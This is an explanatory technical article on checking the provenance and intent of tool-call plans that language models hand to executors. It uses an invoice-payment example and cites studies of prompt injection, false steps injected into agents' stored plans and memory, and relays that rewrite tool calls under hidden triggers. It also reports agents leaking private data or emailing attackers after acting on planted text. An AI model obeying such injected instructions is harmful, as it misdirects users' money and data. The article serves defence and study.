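# Plan provenance and intent verification when a language model hands an executable plan to a tool

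## How a plan passes from a language model to a tool

A large language model only produces text, so it cannot send an email or move money by itself. Developers connect it to tools, which are functions in other software that can do these things, and the model writes out which tool to run and with which inputs. A plan is a machine-readable list of these tool calls, or a program that makes them, that a model writes for other software to execute. A plan's provenance covers who produced it, what it passed through and what influenced it. Intent verification means checking that the plan does what the user asked for and no more. Schema validation, which is usually run before execution, is a narrower check that the plan has the required fields and types and names only permitted tools.

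### Tool calls, planners and executors

Tool calling works in much the same way at the big model providers. For each tool, the developer writes a schema that specifies the tool's name and the inputs it accepts, normally in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request with the list of tools; the model returns a tool call, which contains a tool name and arguments; the application runs the matching code; it sends the output back in a second request; and the model returns a final answer or more calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same division of labour, in which the model emits a structured request and "never runs anything on its own". A few tools, including web search, run on Anthropic's servers, but most tool calls go to functions that developers define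 and run themselves.

A language model's output always passes through other code before it has any effect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. The harness, which together with the model makes up an agent, builds the prompt, processes the model's answer, calls the tools and keeps track of state.

Many agents divide the work further, between a planner that turns the user's request into a complete plan and an executor that carries it out one step at a time. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this plan-then-execute design in detail. The planner is a capable model together with its prompt and context. The executor can be a smaller model, or a plain loop that reads each step and calls the function it names. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*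 (2026) treats ReWOO as the starting point for this design. ReWOO's planner wrote out all the subtasks first, using variables for results that did not exist yet, so the system did not have to replan after every result.

The main alternative is ReAct (short for "reason and act"), where the model picks one action and receives the result before picking the next. A ReAct agent adapts better when a tool returns something unexpected, but nobody can inspect the whole course of action beforehand because it does not exist yet. A check can still stop an individual call, but only on the basis of that call.

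### The invoice example

Suppose a user in a company's accounts department types: pay invoice 4471 from Aster Paper, 1,200 euros. Aster Paper is a supplier the company already knows, with a bank account on file. A planner might write this:

```json
{
  "steps": [
    {"id": 1, "tool": "read_invoice", "args": {"invoice": "4471"}},
    {"id": 2, "tool": "find_account", "args": {"supplier": "$1.supplier"}},
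    {"id": 3, "tool": "pay",
     "args": {"account": "$2.account", "amount": 1200, "currency": "EUR"}}
  ]
}
```

`$1.supplier` stands for the supplier's name in the result of step 1, and `$2.account` stands for the account that step 2 finds in the company's own records. So the planner sets the amount when it writes the plan, but the account number is not known until the plan runs.

The same plan can also take the form of a program:

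```python
invoice = read_invoice("4471")
supplier = find_account(invoice["supplier"])
pay(supplier["account"], 1200, "EUR")
```

Both forms are in commercial use. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* has the model write Python code that runs in an isolated container. When the code calls a tool, it pauses while the developer's application runs the tool and returns the result. The attraction is mostly lower cost. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38 percent fewer billed input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) with no change in accuracy, because intermediate results never pass through the model. On τ²-bench, where each turn makes one or two calls in sequence, the program form cost about 8 percent more. The invoice plan is closer to the second case, so it would gain little from being a program.

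Code is a natural way to write loops and conditions, as Anthropic notes in *advanced tool use*, but these make a plan harder to review because the calls a program makes may depend on data that arrives while it runs. Anyone can read the JSON plan from top to bottom and count three calls.

### Who can alter the plan on the way

One request can cross several organisations. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) describe a request that goes from a person in one place to an agent hosted by a second organisation, then to a model in a third region, and finally to a company's internal interface. The invoice plan takes a shorter route, but different people could change it at each step.

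A plan can be compromised before the model writes it. The agent's software puts the user's request in a prompt with instructions, tool schemas and other relevant text, perhaps including the supplier's latest email. Anyone who wrote part of that text can influence the plan. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. Del Rosario and colleagues regard plan-then-execute as a partial defence, since the planner finishes its work before any tool returns outside text. A hostile line inside invoice 4471 is read only at step 1, after the plan is complete, so it can't add a fourth step, though it can still corrupt the supplier's name that is passed to step 2. A hostile line in an email that was already in the prompt can change the plan itself, so some designs keep such text away from the planner.

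The model provider then runs the model and returns the response. A dishonest provider could return any plan, but most research on tampering assumes an honest one. Even with an honest provider, the response may pass through other software between the model and the customer. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the origin of model responses, lists examples such as gateways, logging components, and middleware that inserts default settings or policy text.

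Many users also choose to send traffic through a relay, or router, which is a service that passes messages between an agent and one or more providers, often at a lower price or to put several accounts behind one key. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the relay, which decrypts the traffic and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. In between, the relay holds everything in plain text, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, and the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the response as a pair, r = (x, c), where x is the prose that a person reads and c is the part that the software executes. For the invoice, x might be a sentence promising to pay Aster Paper 1,200 euros, while c is the JSON above, which a relay can edit without changing x.

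Relays are easy to plug in. Among 25 popular agents and chat programs where a custom connection made sense, Luo and colleagues found 23 that accepted the user's own credentials or a custom endpoint. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 relays and caught 9 (about 2 percent) injecting malicious code, one paid and eight free. The sample came from public communities and from sellers on marketplaces such as Taobao, so the share could be quite different among relays that a large company would contract with. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, separate this problem from prompt injection, which affects what the model writes. A relay changes the text afterwards, so good behaviour by the model is no protection.

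On the user's side, the agent's software parses the response and often tidies it. *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) documents a system that does this. Before validation, the system converts variant spellings of step names to the standard ones, and in the benchmark runs it also replaced malformed or incomplete links between steps with a simple chain in the order listed. These changes are useful, but they mean the validator does not always check exactly what the model wrote. A bug, a bad plug-in or an intruder on the machine could make harmful changes at the same point.

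If the payment has to wait, the software stores the plan in a database or a queue, where anyone with write access can edit it, including an administrator, another service that shares the database, or someone with a stolen password. Program-style plans also leave stored state behind. Anthropic saves an idle container after about five minutes and lets the developer restore it for up to 30 days after its creation. However, the code inside stops waiting for an unanswered tool call after about four minutes, so anyone who has to approve the call must respond before then.

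Del Rosario and colleagues want execution to pause for explicit human approval before any critical or irreversible action, including financial transactions. The approver relies on a screen to see the plan, so whoever controls the screen controls what the approver thinks the plan is. Some designs also let a human or automatic "refiner" rewrite the plan to fix problems that a reviewer has flagged. A more basic problem with the invoice plan is that the approver sees `$2.account` instead of an account number.

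Finally, the executor replaces the variables with values and calls the tools. Anyone who maintains the executor's code can alter the plan at this step. If the executor is a model, it may depart from the plan even without an attacker. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that a generic ReAct loop does not necessarily preserve the structure of a plan it receives. Giving the loop an explicit plan improved results only modestly over giving it none, while executors built for the particular kind of plan did substantially better. These results are a good argument for using plain code as the executor for payments.

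The tool itself may be malicious. In the attacks that *MalTool* (2026) examines, a developer hides harmful code in a tool, a user installs it, and the agent selects it during an ordinary task. A `pay` function containing such code could receive a correct plan and still send the money elsewhere.

### Four questions about one plan

Schema validation checks whether a plan is well formed. It catches the mistake if the planner leaves out the currency or names a tool, `send_money`, that the company does not have. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes a model's arguments fit the schema, provided the schema keeps to a supported subset of JSON Schema. Anthropic also has a strict setting, but does not support it for tools that a program calls. Harikumar's system goes beyond single calls and runs seven checks on the whole plan. These confirm, among other things, that every step exists in a fixed registry,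 that each step's output has the type the next step needs, that the steps do not form a loop and that no required parameter is missing. On 50 tasks built around schema traps, the system completed 44, against 20 for GPT-4.1 and 26 for Claude Sonnet when those models wrote code freely. The gain comes from the whole design, including the fixed registry, rather than the checks alone, but such checks add little overhead and are plainly worth having.

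A plan can be changed while it waits in the database. If someone replaces `$2.account` with their own bank account number, the plan still passes validation because the field is present and holds a string, and the money goes to the wrong account.

A plan may not come from the planner named on its label. Suppose another service with access to the queue inserts its own plan to pay an invoice that nobody asked to pay, and labels it as the planner's work. Nobody has altered the plan since it was written, but the label is false. Schema validation cannot detect this because it checks only the plan's structure.

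A plan can be well formed, unaltered and from the right planner, yet still not be what the user wanted. For example, the planner might write 12000 instead of 1200, by mistake or because of something in an email. Harikumar ran into an accidental version of this problem during development. A task called for a descending sort, but the sort direction was an optional parameter with a default, and the output came out in the wrong order. It still passed a test that checked only for the right column. Harikumar then made the direction a required parameter. The planner must now state a direction, but it can still state the wrong one, because the validator checks that the parameter is present, not that its value makes sense.

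One attack can cause several of these failures. For example, a relay that rewrites the account number delivers a plan that was changed in transit, contains a step the planner never wrote, and does something the user did not want.

### The cryptographic terms

Cryptography can help show whether a plan has changed and who produced it. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to the *Cryptographic hash function* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it should also be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output, or an input that yields an output chosen in advance. The output, called a digest or hash value, serves as a fingerprint of the content. Changing 1200 to 1201 in the invoice plan changes the digest, but so does adding a space. Systems that compare digests therefore need a canonical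 form, which is one fixed way of writing each plan.

Computing a digest takes no secret, so a person who alters the plan can compute a new digest to match. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents this because it is a checksum computed from both the data and a secret key shared by the sender and receiver. According to NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* entry, it detects both intentional and accidental changes. Since both sides hold the same key, either could have produced the code.

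A public-key signature removes that ambiguity. IEEE's *Digital signatures* explains that the signer uses a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. If the planner's service signed the invoice plan, the executor could confirm where the plan came from but could not forge a signature. The signature would also verify on the 12,000-euro version if the planner had written that.

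A nonce is a random or non-repeating value that a sender includes in a message so that the receiver can tell a new message from a replay. NIST's *nonce* entry describes this use. Without a nonce, somebody could resubmit last month's signed plan for invoice 4471, and Aster Paper would receive a second 1,200 euros because the signature would still be valid.

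## Why a valid plan is not proof of its source

In many systems validation is the last check before a plan runs, but passing it cannot show that the plan came from the planner. Suppose a validator V takes a plan and returns accept or reject, and somebody replaces the planner's plan p with another plan p′. If V accepts both, its output is the same in either case and cannot reveal the replacement. A more thorough V has the same limit, because it still doesn't receive the plan's history as an input.

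The argument assumes that an attacker can find a substitute plan p′ that passes validation. This is usually easy because schemas are rarely secret. A relay, for example, receives the schema with every request. An attacker can run the same checks in private and correct the forgery until it passes.

Passing validation can be slight evidence against a plan being genuine, because models sometimes make formatting mistakes that a careful forger avoids. If 95 percent of genuine plans and all forged plans pass, then by Bayes' rule a pass multiplies the odds that a plan is genuine by 0.95, which is too small a change to act on. Validation is much better at catching random damage, such as a message cut off halfway, because such damage rarely produces another valid plan.

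A check of origin therefore needs a second input s besides the plan p, so it has the form W(p, s). The input s might be a signature, or a digest of the original plan that the company stores separately. Someone who replaces p with p′ must not be able to produce an s′ for which W(p′, s′) accepts. A label naming the planner fails this condition, as does a plain digest sent with the plan, because a forger can produce either one.

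### One changed value in the invoice plan

Suppose an attacker's account number replaces `$2.account` in step 3 of the invoice plan. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), which proposes a method for improving tool calls, uses the three usual schema checks, on tool names, argument names and value types. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before acting. Its validator also runs checks across steps, including one that the plan defines each variable before using it. The altered plan passes all four of these checks.

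| Check | Original step 3 | Altered step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | `pay` | `pay` |
| Argument names match and none is missing | `account`, `amount`, `currency` | `account`, `amount`, `currency` |
| Values have the declared types | string, number, string | string, number, string |
| The plan defines variables before using them | `$2.account` comes from step 2 | no variable to check |

Checking the account number's format would not help either. International bank account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors, but the attacker's account is real, so its check digits are correct. The only oddity left is that step 2 now looks up an account number that no later step uses. A validator could reject plans with unused results, but the attacker could then change the supplier's name in step 2 instead. *SPA* claims only that plans are structurally well-formed at this stage and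 leaves security to a separate analysis of where data flows.

### Stricter checks

The company could accept fewer plans by forbidding literal account numbers in `pay`, so that every payment has to use an account that `find_account` returned. This would stop the attack above and prevent payments to any outsider who is not a supplier. But if the company has 300 suppliers, a plan could still pay any of them instead of Aster Paper, and the validator would accept it.

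Checking values against limits doesn't prove a plan's source either. ArkForge's *Structured Output Validation Is Not Authorization* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells signed execution records, gives the example of a support agent that may refund up to 200 euros but issues a refund of 4,800. The call passes because the schema requires only a number. A policy rule that compares the amount with the limit would block it, but would still allow a 190-euro refund that someone had redirected to the wrong customer.

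Constrained decoding enforces a schema more strongly. While the model writes, the software running it rules out any next token that would break the required format, so the output always parses. This happens before the plan leaves the provider, so it doesn't protect the plan from later changes. It also does little to make the content correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's tool calls with the expected function and arguments. For the Llama and Mistral models, which already produced valid calls every time, adding the schema constraint changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

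With small models, the constraint can make answers less accurate. In the main experiment of *The Constraint Tax* (2026), it raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5 to 100 percent, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 percent. These errors concern correctness rather than origin, but they show that passing a validity check can be a poor guide to a plan's contents.

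In their study of relays, Liu and colleagues tested allow-lists more directly by building a gate that blocks shell commands (text commands to the operating system) if they fetch files from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), which goes through the full paper, reports that the gate blocked all 1,000 altered commands in a synthetic test set and wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless ones. In a second test, the attacker knew about the gate and kept the harmful code within what the list allowed, and the gate missed every sample. The gate is still worth having because it needs few resources and stops careless attackers.

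The same researchers tried scoring each call for suspicious features. This flagged 89 percent of plainly altered commands, but only half of those in which the attacker had swapped one software package for another. It also wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless calls. A score is more graded than a choice between accept and reject, but it is still computed from the returned call alone, with no original for comparison.

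Suppose the company tightens its rule until exactly one plan passes: pay 1,200 euros for invoice 4471 to the account on file for Aster Paper. The rule now rejects every replacement, but it does so by comparing p with a second input, a reference plan p₀ that somebody had to know in advance and write into the rule. The check's usefulness depends on who can edit p₀. If the rule is in the same database as the plan, an intruder with write access can change both. A match also shows only that the content is right, not who sent it. For a payment, the company needs little else except protection against somebody submitting the same plan twice.

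### False steps in a stored plan

Web agents, which operate a browser for the user, show what happens when an agent trusts a stored plan because it looks like its own. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them. Agent-E has a planner, run by GPT-4o, that breaks the user's request into subtasks, and a separate navigation component that carries them out. After every step, the planner reviews progress, adjusts the plan if necessary and hands out the next subtask. Browser-use has no separate planner. Its controller, also run by GPT-4o, picks one action at a time, based on the goal and its record of what it has done so far.

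The attacker in this study could only add text to the agent's stored context, and could not change the user's request, the web pages, the system prompt or the agent's code. Patlan and colleagues consider this realistic because agents often keep their context on the user's device or with an outside cloud service, where a malicious browser extension or a badly secured database may expose it. They added false steps to Agent-E's stored plan, an attack they call plan injection. Browser-use keeps no such plan, so they altered its memory instead.

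The first benchmark covered four attack aims, with 15 cases for each and five runs per case. Agent-E resisted false facts fairly well. False steps unrelated to the user's task never changed a factual answer, and those written to fit the task did so in 18.7 percent of attempts. Opinions were much easier to steer, with success rates of 70.7 percent for unrelated steps and 94.7 percent for related ones. Related steps got an advertisement into the answer in 78.7 percent of attempts. Unrelated steps never leaked private data, but related ones did in 35.6 percent of attempts, and a chain of steps leading gradually from the user's task to the leak did in 53.3 percent.

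A second benchmark used 45 browsing tasks on real websites, where attacks tried to obtain the user's name, address and date of birth. Without defences, both Agent-E and Browser-use leaked data in more than 80 percent of attempts, whether the attack came through a web page or the stored context. The researchers then added safety instructions to the system prompt and markers labelling web content as data. These measures made attacks through web pages much less successful, but attacks using chained steps in the stored context still succeeded 46 percent of the time against Agent-E and 63 percent against Browser-use.

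The split between planner and executor helped somewhat, mostly against crude attacks. It didn't prevent the rest because Agent-E's planner reviews whether steps are relevant to the user's task but cannot check who wrote them. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it receives its own earlier plan as text in the prompt, where an added line looks like any other. The markers around web content didn't help because the false step was in the plan, outside the markers. Planning first has the advantage that the plan is complete before any hostile page arrives, but this helps only if the plan then stays as the planner wrote it.

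GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current ones. Somewhat newer models did no better in a related test. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) appended hostile instructions to the message that a planner sends to its executor, across banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. The executor carried out the harmful action in about 61 percent of runs with small GPT-5 models and 85 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks on the planner's own input succeeded more often, at 82 and 89 percent, presumably because a corrupted planner misdirects every later step. The executor in these tests is a language model, which can treat an appended sentence as an instruction. An executor written in ordinary code would ignore the sentence, but it would run an extra step written in the correct format.

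Results from October 2026 show that newer models can still act on text planted in their memory, though the attack was different. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), the attacker plants a false company policy in a document, and the agent saves it to memory itself and acts on it in a later session. With simulated tools, 18 of 29 hosted models sent an email to the attacker in at least one run, and 7 did so in at least nine runs out of ten. No Anthropic model did so in more than one run in ten in the main test, and Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly declined to store the instruction. A signature on the memory entry would not have protected the other models, because the agent wrote the entry itself.

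### Relays that rewrite tool calls

Patlan and colleagues inserted the false steps themselves, while Liu and colleagues looked for replacements that other people were already making and found the 9 relays out of 428 that injected malicious code. According to Crosley, they opened an account with each relay, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back, and watched for unexpected network traffic, file changes and processes. They counted a relay as injecting only if it had turned a call into a command or software dependency under an attacker's control. The altered calls kept the original tool name and still fitted the schema. A coding agent's tools run with the developer's permissions, as Xie and colleagues point out, so such a command can do whatever the developer can.

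The researchers also sent working credentials for Amazon's cloud service through the relays as bait. Somebody used the credentials sent through 17 of the 400 free relays, and one free relay emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet holding less than 50 dollars. Neither happened with any of the 28 paid relays. A relay can steal a credential just by reading the traffic and leave the plan unchanged, so no check on the plan will reveal the theft.

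Nine is probably an undercount for this sample. Two of the nine relays hid their behaviour by altering calls only under certain conditions. One started after 50 requests, and the other did so only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user, on projects in two particular programming languages. The researchers would have missed any relay whose trigger their tests didn't set off. The sample also provides little evidence on whether paid relays are safer, since one in 28 paid relays is too few to compare with eight in 400 free ones.

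Users often cannot tell whose relays they depend on, because relays buy access from other relays and the user picks only the first. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys. Other operators routed customers through them, and the decoys carried 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so no person would have checked an altered command before it ran.

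A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no injection in 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup requests from 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. This is compatible with the earlier result. If every relay had the same 2 percent chance of being malicious, a sample of 20 would contain no malicious ones about two-thirds of the time. The samples also differ. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English interfaces that took cards or PayPal, and they sent single requests without the real credentials or running tools that might have set off an attack. Because of these differences, they warn against pooling their rates with those of earlier studies.

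Wu and colleagues found four relays that returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. All four had stopped by the second round of tests, 11 to 18 days later, and Wu and colleagues do not accuse anyone of malice. Schema validation would have missed these calls, because a call like this can be well formed. The client can recognise it as wrong only by comparing it with its own copy of the original request, which the relay cannot alter.

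### Replacements without an attacker

Ordinary bugs can also give a validator the wrong content. *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a bug in the official TypeScript SDK for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The bug affected versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 and was fixed in 1.26.0. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536*, every client numbered its messages from zero, so if a server handled several clients through one shared instance, two messages could carry the same number. One client's response could then go to the other, even if the server had correctly authorised both requests.

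If two clerks pay invoices through such a server at the same moment, the lookup in step 2 could return the account of the other clerk's supplier. Aster Paper's money would then go to another company, even though the account is genuine and in the right format. A planner that writes invoice 4417 instead of 4471 causes a similar problem if both invoices exist.

Automatic repair like that in Harikumar's system is more common, and developers add it on purpose. Speakeasy's *tool call healing* describes a commercial product that uses best-effort parsing to try to fix malformed JSON in tool calls. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes software between the model and the tool that corrects wrong argument names and types. Combined with better prompts, this software raised BFCL scores by 14.2 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for better prompts alone. Few developers would give up a gain that large. But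 a repaired plan comes partly from the planner and partly from the repair software, and the validator returns the same verdict whichever of them supplied a value.

Some repairs can change what a plan does. The system in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) drops any top-level argument that the tool's schema does not list. If a call still fails after simpler repairs, a language model rewrites it using the error message, and the system checks the result against the same schema. If the planner had added `"only_if_unpaid": true` to the payment and `pay` had no such argument, the system would delete the condition. The rest of the call would pass the schema check, and the company might pay the invoice twice.

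Even a tool call that nobody tries to repair can change before it reaches the program that runs it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had issued during real work on Windows machines. Each command passes through several layers of software, which may interpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks differently. The shell tool in Anthropic's Claude Code altered 12 percent of commands containing code, escape sequences or long text. When the change affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in about 81 percent of cases. All ten agent programs that the researchers measured altered at least some calls.

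These faults also lead people to blame the wrong author. A method that judged failures from the agents' logs attributed 95 percent of them to the model, although the software path had caused more than half. The logs contained the command as the model wrote it and the result, but not what each layer had received. Yang and colleagues recorded this as well and compared it with the original command. Comparing the raw text was unreliable because commands with different spellings can mean the same thing. In one test, it marked 15 of 35 unchanged pairs as changed.

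## Canonical forms and content hashes

Comparing digests of raw text would be as unreliable as comparing the text itself, because the same plan can be written in many ways. JSON allows fields in any order, with or without line breaks, and the amount in the invoice plan could appear as `1200`, `1200.0` or `1.2e3`. Gateways and client libraries often read a plan and write it out again, which can change any of these details.

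One remedy is to keep the planner's exact bytes. JSON Web Signature, a common format for signed data, encodes the content as an opaque block of text that intermediate software has no need to reformat. The alternative is to send the plan as ordinary JSON and have each side convert it to a canonical form just before hashing. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) takes the second approach, mainly because signed data then stays ordinary JSON. This approach requires everyone who computes a digest to follow exactly the same canonicalization rules.

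### From plan to digest

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that bases its decisions on a canonical form of each tool call instead of on what the model wrote. Faramesh handles one call at a time, but the same steps work for a whole plan:

1. Parse the model's output into fixed fields for the actor, target system, operation, resource, parameters, scope of impact and context. Discard the model's explanations and reasoning.
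2. Fill in the default for every optional argument that the model left out.
3. Normalise the values, so that `prod` and `production`, for example, both become `production`.
4. Put the fields in a fixed order.
5. Serialise the result, which means writing it out as one sequence of bytes.
6. Hash those bytes to get the digest.

A gate and an executor can parse the same bytes into different calls (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, 2026), so both must use the same object from step 1.

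RFC 8785, also called the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, gives exact rules for steps 4 and 5. Software sorts the field names at every level, keeps lists in their original order, removes whitespace between elements, writes each number in one standard way and encodes the text as UTF-8. No object may contain the same field name twice. The RFC is informational, not an internet standard, but several open-source libraries implement it.

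The scheme treats numbers as double-precision values, the usual computer format for decimals, which holds about 16 significant digits. Whole numbers above 9,007,199,254,740,991 can lose their last digits, so two long account numbers that differ only at the end could get the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as strings. The scheme leaves strings unchanged, but Unicode allows "é" to be either one character or an "e" followed by an accent, so a supplier's name could have two digests even though it looks the same on screen. The scheme also does not fill in defaults, since JSON has none, so the company has to do that beforehand.

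Sorting the fields is not enough if other formatting rules can vary between implementations. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, sorts field names, but whether `1` and `1.0` count as equal depends on how the software parsed the number earlier. Its rule for omitting empty fields depends on the data model in the Rust or TypeScript code. If two implementations differ on any of these rules, verification fails even though the message has not changed.

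Faramesh maps more variants to the same canonical form than RFC 8785 does. Fatmi traces three versions of one email. The second reorders the fields, and the third adds a space at the end of the body and an empty metadata field. All three get the same digest, but under RFC 8785 the third would get a different one. Fatmi's canonical text also begins with the tool name, whereas alphabetical sorting would put the body first, so the two schemes produce different canonical text even for the plainest version of the email.

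Normalising too little is safer than normalising too much. If the software misses an equivalence, the digests differ and somebody has to review a harmless change. But if it treats two different actions as the same, an approval for one is also valid for the other, and nobody notices. A trailing space doesn't matter in an email, but it might in a password or a shell command. Fatmi also uses a table of aliases that maps `billing` to `svc_billing`, which is safe only while both names refer to the same service. For payments, it makes sense to merge only spellings that the tool's schema guarantees are equivalent, and to accept a few false alarms.

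In Fatmi's tests, 10,000 equivalent requests all produced the same digest, and the executor rejected all 10,000 attempts to use an existing permit for a different action. The second result is more informative, because a function that gave every action the same digest would also pass the first test. Canonicalising a call took a median of 0.42 milliseconds on an Apple M1 computer, which is negligible next to the time a language model takes to write the call.

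None of this makes the action a good one. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) compared their own system with Faramesh on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of cases under Faramesh and 31.5 percent with no defence. The small improvement is unsurprising, because Fatmi deliberately leaves the correctness of intent out of scope.

### The digest of the invoice plan

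Suppose `pay` also has an optional argument, `urgent`, which is false by default. After the software fills in the default and applies RFC 8785, the invoice plan looks like this, with line breaks added for reading:

```json
{"steps":[
{"args":{"invoice":"4471"},"id":1,"tool":"read_invoice"},
{"args":{"supplier":"$1.supplier"},"id":2,"tool":"find_account"},
{"args":{"account":"$2.account","amount":1200,"currency":"EUR",
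"urgent":false},"id":3,"tool":"pay"}]}
```

Call its digest d1. Various changes to the planner's original text then have these effects:

| Change | Digest |
|---|---|
| Different field order or extra spaces | d1 |
| `1200.0` instead of `1200` | d1 |
| `"urgent": false` written out | d1 |
| An attacker's account number instead of `$2.account` | d2 |
| `"urgent": true` | d3 |
| Steps 1 and 2 in the opposite order | d4 |

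The version with digest d2 passed every schema check, but an executor that holds a trustworthy copy of d1 can reject it without knowing anything about bank accounts. The executor would also reject a plan that does the same thing as the d1 plan but numbers its steps 10, 20 and 30 and adjusts the variables to match. Renumbering the steps by position before hashing would prevent this false alarm. No canonical form can remove larger differences, such as the use of different tools to reach the same result, so some gates authorise a plan's effects instead of its exact text.

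### What the digest has to cover

The digest d1 covers only the steps. An approval of d1 would still be valid for another clerk, next month, or after an update to `pay`. To prevent this, the company can put the plan inside a larger object and hash that:

```json
{
  "tag": "payment-plan-v1",
  "plan": {"steps": ["the three steps above"]},
  "tools": {"read_invoice": "2.1", "find_account": "1.4", "pay": "3.0"},
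  "user": "clerk-17",
  "session": "s-208",
  "nonce": "n-1",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The tag states what kind of object is being hashed. *AEX* puts a different fixed tag in front of requests, responses and other objects before hashing them, and *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, does the same for robot missions. Without tags, software might accept a digest of one kind of record as a digest of another. *AuthGuard-R* also includes the version in the hashed content, so that nobody can change what the fields mean without invalidating old digests.

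The tools need version numbers because a name like `pay` doesn't identify the code behind it. If somebody replaces that code, the plan keeps its digest but may do something else. A digest of the tool's code would be stronger than a version number, since a dishonest publisher can change the code without changing the number.

The planner should not supply the user and session, because a compromised planner could name anyone. In Ma and Schmid's system, the agent proposes only an action and its inputs. A trusted gateway then adds the authenticated caller, the session and other context, including the versions of the policy, the schema and the objects involved. The gateway computes the digest with a secret key, and the executor recomputes it before acting. For payments, the scheme in *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the vendor ChainIT, also includes the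 payer, the payee, the money's source and destination, the fees and the payment network.

The digest also has to cover every argument. The test system in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) used permission tokens that covered the tool's name, a scope, the issuer and the issue and expiry times, but not the arguments. Such a token for `pay` would authorize a payment of 12,000 euros as well as one of 1,200 if both fell within its scope. A variant instead covered a digest of the arguments and a nonce. It rejected all 452 attempts to reuse a token, but each attempt came immediately after the first use and within one running process, so the test does not show whether reuse would be rejected after a restart.

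An identifier for the invoice or other object is no substitute for a nonce. In *TRAP* (2026), a study of replayed tool results, checking only the object's identifier stopped one kind of replay but failed every time the replay repeated an action on the same object. The nonce must be part of the hashed content, since otherwise someone could attach a new nonce to an old plan. The gate must also record the nonces it has accepted, because the digest alone doesn't show whether a plan has already run.

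Faramesh treats requests with the same digest as one request, and in Fatmi's test a million copies sent through 64 parallel workers never caused a double execution. But if Aster Paper sent the same bill every month and the hashed action contained neither an invoice number nor a nonce, the second genuine payment would be treated as a retry of the first. If every attempt had a new nonce, a retry after a lost connection would count as a new payment. Each user request should therefore have its own nonce, which stays the same across retries.

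A plan's digest can still match after the circumstances have changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an application that approves marking an invoice as paid, after which the company blocklists the vendor. The paper's system ties the approval to the current revision of the task's state, as well as to the plan's revision, the policy, an expiry time and a single use, so the blocklisting invalidates the approval.

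A digest can also cover too much. If it included the planner's explanation, two identical payments with differently worded reasons would have different digests. If it included a snapshot of the whole accounts database, correcting an unrelated address would invalidate every waiting plan. Including only the version of Aster Paper's own record would be enough. A reasonable rule is to include whatever the gate, the approver or the executor relies on, and leave out the rest. What they rely on can depend on the design. In *SPA*, each tool call in a plan carries a note on why the planner is taking that step. The digest can omit the note if nobody acts on it, but should cover it if an approver reads it before agreeing, because a changed note could mislead them.

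Faramesh puts the expiry time in the permit, alongside the action's digest, instead of including it in the digest. The action then keeps the same digest over time, so the company can look up an old action and test whether today's policy would allow it. Either arrangement works as long as whoever holds the plan cannot change the expiry time.

### One digest for the plan or one per step

A single digest for the whole plan reveals any change to its steps, including a missing step or a new order. But the plan must be complete before it can be hashed, and if the agent later replans, even a small correction produces a new digest. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) accepts this as a rule. Its executor never changes the structure of an existing plan version. Any structural change requires a new version, which the software can check again before running it.

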